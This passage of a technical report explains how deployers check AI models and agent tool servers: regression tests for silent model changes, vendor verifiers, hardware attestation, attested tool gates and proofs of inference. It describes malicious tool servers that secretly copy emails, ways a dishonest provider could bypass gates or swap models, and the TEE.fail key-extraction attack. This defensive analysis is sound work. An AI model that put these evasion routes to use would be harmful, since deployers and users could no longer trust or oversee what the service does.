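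Deployers can measure this with regression tests, which repeat a fixed set of tasks and check the results. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, suggest writing down what the model must do, grouping the tests by risk and setting a separate limit for each group. An overall average could hide a serious failure in one group behind improvements elsewhere. For the company that answers customers' letters, the tests might look like this:

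| Risk | What the test checks | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Email goes to the wrong person | The recipient matches the customer in the letter | No failures |
| Tool call does not work | All fields fit the tool's schema | No failures |
| Customer gets wrong information | The refund amount matches the order | At least 95% correct |

The agent should run these tasks with a test copy of the email tool and fixed tool definitions, so that a change in the tool does not look like a change in the model.

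Chishti and colleagues call the final step a compatibility gate, which blocks an update that exceeds a limit. The gate works when a deployer chooses to move to a new snapshot, but a silent change is already in use by the time the tests find it. The deployer can then only limit the damage, for instance by adjusting the prompt, switching to another model or sending the agent's drafts to a person.

One study tested seven Claude models with 25 prompts, each repeated three to five times. Database and login functions stayed fairly stable between models, while tasks that required a strict data format often broke. One database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test on one day and failed a security check the next, which the researchers interpret as a possible silent change. This is weak evidence, because a model that made that mistake in one answer out of five would still pass three times in a row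 about half the time.

Smaller declines take more tasks to detect, even though they may affect thousands of customers. *AgentAssay (2026)* describes an agent whose accuracy at routing support tickets falls from 93% to 71% after a silent update. To have an 80% chance of detecting this decline at the 5% significance level, a deployer needs about 47 tasks before the update and 47 after it. Detecting a fall from 95% to 90% would take about 435 before and 435 after.

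A deployer can control the cost by running a cheap statistical test every hour and the full set of tasks after an alarm. Chauvin and colleagues recommend their method for this purpose. They describe an earlier project that ran a general benchmark on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. The deployer should still run the full set of tasks on a schedule, perhaps weekly, because the cheap test can miss a change that matters.

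### Public checks of third-party hosts

Developers of open models have their own reason to test hosts, since users may blame the model for a host's mistakes. Moonshot AI publishes the *K2 Vendor Verifier*, a test for companies that host its Kimi models. The company explains that customers often choose a host by speed and price and overlook differences in accuracy.

The verifier focuses on tool calls, which makes it especially useful for agents. According to *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, EvalScope's documentation for an adapted version, the verifier sends a host the official set of conversations and tool definitions. It then compares the host's answers with those from Moonshot's own endpoint, checking whether the model called a tool and whether the call was correct.

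In the results from 15 November 2025, Moonshot's endpoint for Kimi K2 Thinking produced 1,958 tool calls, all of which fitted the tools' schemas. Fireworks also produced no invalid calls, but it made 13% fewer calls in total (1,703). A deployer who checked only validity would have rated the two hosts equally. The lower count does not prove that Fireworks served different weights, because settings, failed requests or random variation could also have reduced it.

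Serving software can cause such differences even when the provider isn't trying to save money. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer used the verifier to debug Kimi K2's tool calls on vLLM, a popular program for running open models. Anyone who hosts the model with the same software could have the same faults.

A public test also lets hosts prepare for its questions, and its results apply only to the day of the test. Deployers can adapt the method by sending their own conversations and tool definitions to both their host and the developer's endpoint. If the host calls tools less often or fills in different fields, deployers can see which of the agent's tasks are at risk.

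## Hardware and cryptographic proof of what a remote service runs

A client can hash the tool definition that a remote server sends, but not the program that the server runs. Attestation, a signed statement, rooted in hardware, of which software a remote machine is running, can close much of this gap. For models, there are also proofs that do not require a special chip.

### How attestation works

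Attestation usually relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a computer whose memory the processor encrypts. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, a 2026 paper, explains that the machine's operating system never has the encryption keys. According to France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, the aim is for customers to need to trust only the hardware and the software inside the protected area.

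Suppose the provider of the email tool runs it in a TEE. A client could then check it in five steps:

1. When the tool starts, the processor hashes the software it loads. The result is called a measurement.
2. The client sends the server a new random number.
3. The processor signs the measurement, the random number and a public key that the tool has just created. It uses a private key that should never leave the chip.
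4. The client checks that the signature leads back to the chip's manufacturer, that the random number is the one it sent, and that the measurement equals the expected value. The random number stops the server from reusing an old attestation.
5. The client encrypts its requests with the tool's public key, so that only the attested program can read them. Without this step, the provider could show the attestation of an honest machine and process the requests on another.

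If the provider changes the code on Friday to add a blind copy and restarts the tool, the measurement changes. The client can then refuse to send anything, even though the tool's definition and its "Message sent" reply are the same as before.

The measurement covers only what the processor loads at launch. If the program later downloads more code or model weights, the measurement stays the same, so the program has to check the hashes of whatever it downloads. If the malicious package @kolbo/mcp had run in a TEE, its measurement would have stayed the same whatever program it fetched.

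Large models need an additional check because they run on graphics processors (GPUs). The Blackwell paper describes a setup in which the client verifies both a signed measurement from an Intel processor and a report from the NVIDIA GPU. The machine also encrypts data passing between the processor and the GPU.

### Why the expected value has to be public

The client still has to know which measurement is correct. If the provider supplies it privately, the provider can give one customer the measurement of an altered tool, and the attestation will match. A client could pin the first measurement it sees, but every routine update would raise an alarm. A public log of approved measurements avoids both problems.

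Apple has combined attestation with such a log since 2024 in Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. In *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises to publish the measurements of all PCC code in an append-only log. A user's device encrypts a request only for machines whose attested measurements match a release in the log. To run a version that secretly stored requests, Apple would have to log that version too, and anyone could see that a new release existed.

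Apple also publishes the software so that researchers can examine it. It does so within 90 days of the log entry or by the time the relevant software update is available, whichever is sooner. Until then, outsiders may know that the software has changed without being able to find out how.

PCC also makes it difficult to give one user a different service. An outside company relays requests and hides the user's network address, and the system that assigns requests to machines does not receive the user's identity. Each device encrypts its request so that only some of the machines can read it, so a single compromised machine could read only a small share of the traffic. An attacker who wanted one person's data would have to compromise much of the system, which would be more likely to be noticed.

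### Current offers

In June 2026, Apple began extending PCC to Google's data centres, using Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the full set of protections would arrive gradually over the summer. Meta's similar service for WhatsApp, Private Processing, uses AMD and NVIDIA hardware, attestation and a system for making its software releases transparent (Meta, 2025; last updated October 2026).

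For the first release of its Private AI Compute, Google gave outsiders less to verify, relying on an external auditor's review of the design and leaving further attestation for later. NCC Group (2025), which audited the service, found two faults that could have taken it down and a theoretical way to identify users from the timing of requests. An audit like this can find problems that a measurement would never reveal. But it covers the system only at the time of the audit, so customers cannot use it to check whether the software has changed since.

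Apple, Meta and Google built these services mainly for their own products. A deployer who wants attested inference for an agent can instead rent a protected machine and run an open model on it. Google Cloud provides code and a tutorial for building an application whose prompts only the protected server can decrypt. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that Google had begun a preview of cheaper protected GPU machines, and that DigiCert would provide attestation independent of Google's checks.

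### Attested tool servers

Several papers from 2026 apply attestation to agents, but they use the word for different things. Alfredo Metere's *Attested Tool-Server Admission* describes a system in production that checks only a server's signed clearance and does not measure any software.

In tests, Metere's client rejected all 14,378 forged clearances that a language model produced. This is weak evidence, because the model had no signing key and could not have produced a valid signature. Public servers do not yet publish such clearances, so for Google's Gmail server the client relies on a signed description supplied with the agent software. Metere also says that the check does not detect changes made after a server is admitted.

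*A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes keeping signed records, which include a hash of each tool's dependencies, in a log like those used for certificates. As with other logs, the operator of a remote server could still run a different version than the one logged.

*ACLE-MCP* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an attested tool server. It checks the server's program shortly before each important call, because a provider could switch programs after being checked at connection. It then issues a short-lived permit for that call, tied to the program, the caller's key, the tool and the allowed field values. A gate in front of the tool verifies the permit just before the tool runs.

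The attestation has to be very recent. In simulations of attacks that exploited the delay between the check and the call, the gate blocked all of them when it accepted attestations up to 50 milliseconds old. It blocked 60% when the limit was 500 milliseconds and none when it was five seconds. These figures depend on the delays in the simulation, but they show why checking once at connection is not enough.

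The full system slowed ordinary calls only slightly. In one set of tests, 95% of them finished within 15.3 milliseconds, compared with 12.2 milliseconds when the server checked only the caller's login. The researchers simulated the attestations in their main tests, so these times leave out any delay from real hardware. They separately connected a software imitation of a security chip to show that the parts work together.

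A more basic limitation is that the provider controls the gate. The researchers assume that nobody can bypass it, which is reasonable if an intruder has altered only the tool, but a dishonest provider could route calls around it. To rule that out, the deployer would need proof that the gate runs inside the attested software and that every call passes through it.

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) checks the calling agent instead of the tool server. An organisation that receives a request compares the agent's model, tools and system prompt with the versions that the agent's owner approved. The researchers tested this in a single-process simulation. In the 11 attack scenarios run in every configuration, the share of attacks stopped rose from 40% to 80%.

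The checks stopped every attempt to substitute another model. Without them, every attempt succeeded, because the substitute, GPT-3.5-Turbo, did the work. All the checks together took about 174 microseconds per request. But they depend on what the agent's own machine reports, so a dishonest owner could name the approved model and run another. Nguyen and Husain suggest hardware attestation as a remedy but have not built it.

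### Proofs that need no trusted chip

Anyone with a language model's weights can repeat the calculation that produced an answer. This makes it possible to check the model without trusting a chip maker.

An activation fingerprint, as in the method TOPLOC, is a compact summary of the intermediate numbers a model computes. The provider sends it with the answer. A checker runs the prompt and the answer through a trusted copy of the model and compares the numbers, allowing for rounding differences. This is faster than generating the answer again, because a model can process existing text all at once but has to generate new text one token at a time.

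A matching fingerprint shows that the advertised model processed the text, but not that the model generated it. A provider could generate the answer with a cheaper model and then run the advertised model over it once to get a valid fingerprint.

A token-level check makes this harder. The provider reveals the random seed it used to choose tokens, and the checker works out which token the advertised model would have chosen at each position. Rounding causes occasional mismatches, while a different model causes many. The API-TAIL audit is a looser version that does not need the seed.

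Both checks take computing time for every answer, so a deployer would probably check a random sample, chosen after the provider has sent the answers with their fingerprints or seeds. Like API-TAIL, both need the model's weights.

A zero-knowledge proof avoids this requirement. The provider publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them, and then sends a proof that these weights produced the answer. A customer can verify the proof without seeing the weights, and a changed model would need a new commitment. Commitments need a public list for the same reason measurements do.

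The main obstacle to cryptographic proofs is the computation needed to produce them. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe this overhead as substantial for large models. They consider trusted hardware more promising because it slows inference less, although providers have to adopt it.

None of these proofs would solve the problem with the email tool. They can show that a calculation gave a certain result, but not that the server did nothing else, such as sending a second copy of an email.

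### Attacks on the chips

Attestation works only as long as the chip's signing key stays secret. In October 2025, researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that records encrypted data with a device placed between a server's memory modules and their slots. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), the attack works because the processors encrypt the same data at the same memory address identically every time, so an attacker can see when values repeat and work out secrets from the pattern.

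The device costs less than $1,000 to build. According to The Hacker News (2025), the researchers extracted attestation keys, in some cases from fully updated machines that still had trusted status. An attacker with such a key can sign any measurement. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post, reports that the researchers signed a nonsensical measurement, which passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. SecurityWeek reports that the attack also defeats NVIDIA's GPU attestation, which relies on the processor's attestation.

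Intel and AMD say their products are not designed to withstand this kind of physical attack. A software update cannot fix the encryption, so a full fix requires new processors.

This is a serious weakness because attestation should protect customers from the company that runs the machine, and that company can physically open it. *TEE Anchor* points out that well-guarded data centres are safer, since an attacker has to install the device on the machine. Guarding helps against outsiders, but a deployer still has to trust the data centre's operator, which is easier with a large cloud company than with an unknown reseller that owns its servers.

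Apple reduces this risk for PCC on Google Cloud by keeping an append-only record of every machine in the system. A key stolen from a machine outside the system should therefore be useless. For the most sensitive components, Apple also bases attestation on hardware from at least two independent manufacturers, so breaking one manufacturer's chip should not be enough to fake an attestation.

Some attacks do not require opening the machine. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys.

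Even if nobody attacks the chips, customers have to trust the companies that make them. *PAL\*M* (2026), a system for attesting facts about large models, assumes that Intel's and NVIDIA's hardware works correctly and excludes physical attacks. Most deployers cannot check that assumption themselves.

### What a correct measurement leaves open

An attested tool may depend on unattested services. The email tool must pass each message to a mail service, and the tool's measurement does not cover that service's software. If the tool reads the mail service's address from a settings file that the measurement does not cover, the provider can also redirect the emails without changing the measurement. Ding and colleagues' system can restrict a tool to an approved list of services, but only if the provider declares those services or the system can observe the traffic.

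A correct measurement also does not show that the code is harmless. If the publisher of postmark-mcp had run version 1.0.16 in a TEE, the attestation would have identified the code that added the blind copy. A client with the previous version's measurement would have noticed a change, but somebody would still have had to read the code to learn what it did. The server that Fogel described would have caused no alarm, because its code never changed.

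Attestation does not catch mistakes in software that an honest developer has approved. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a flaw in the software that sets up PCC machines. The flaw let an attacker write files with full privileges and undermine the system's privacy protections. A machine running the flawed release could pass attestation because Apple had approved that software. The researcher found the flaw with the tools Apple provides for examining PCC and received a $150,000 award.
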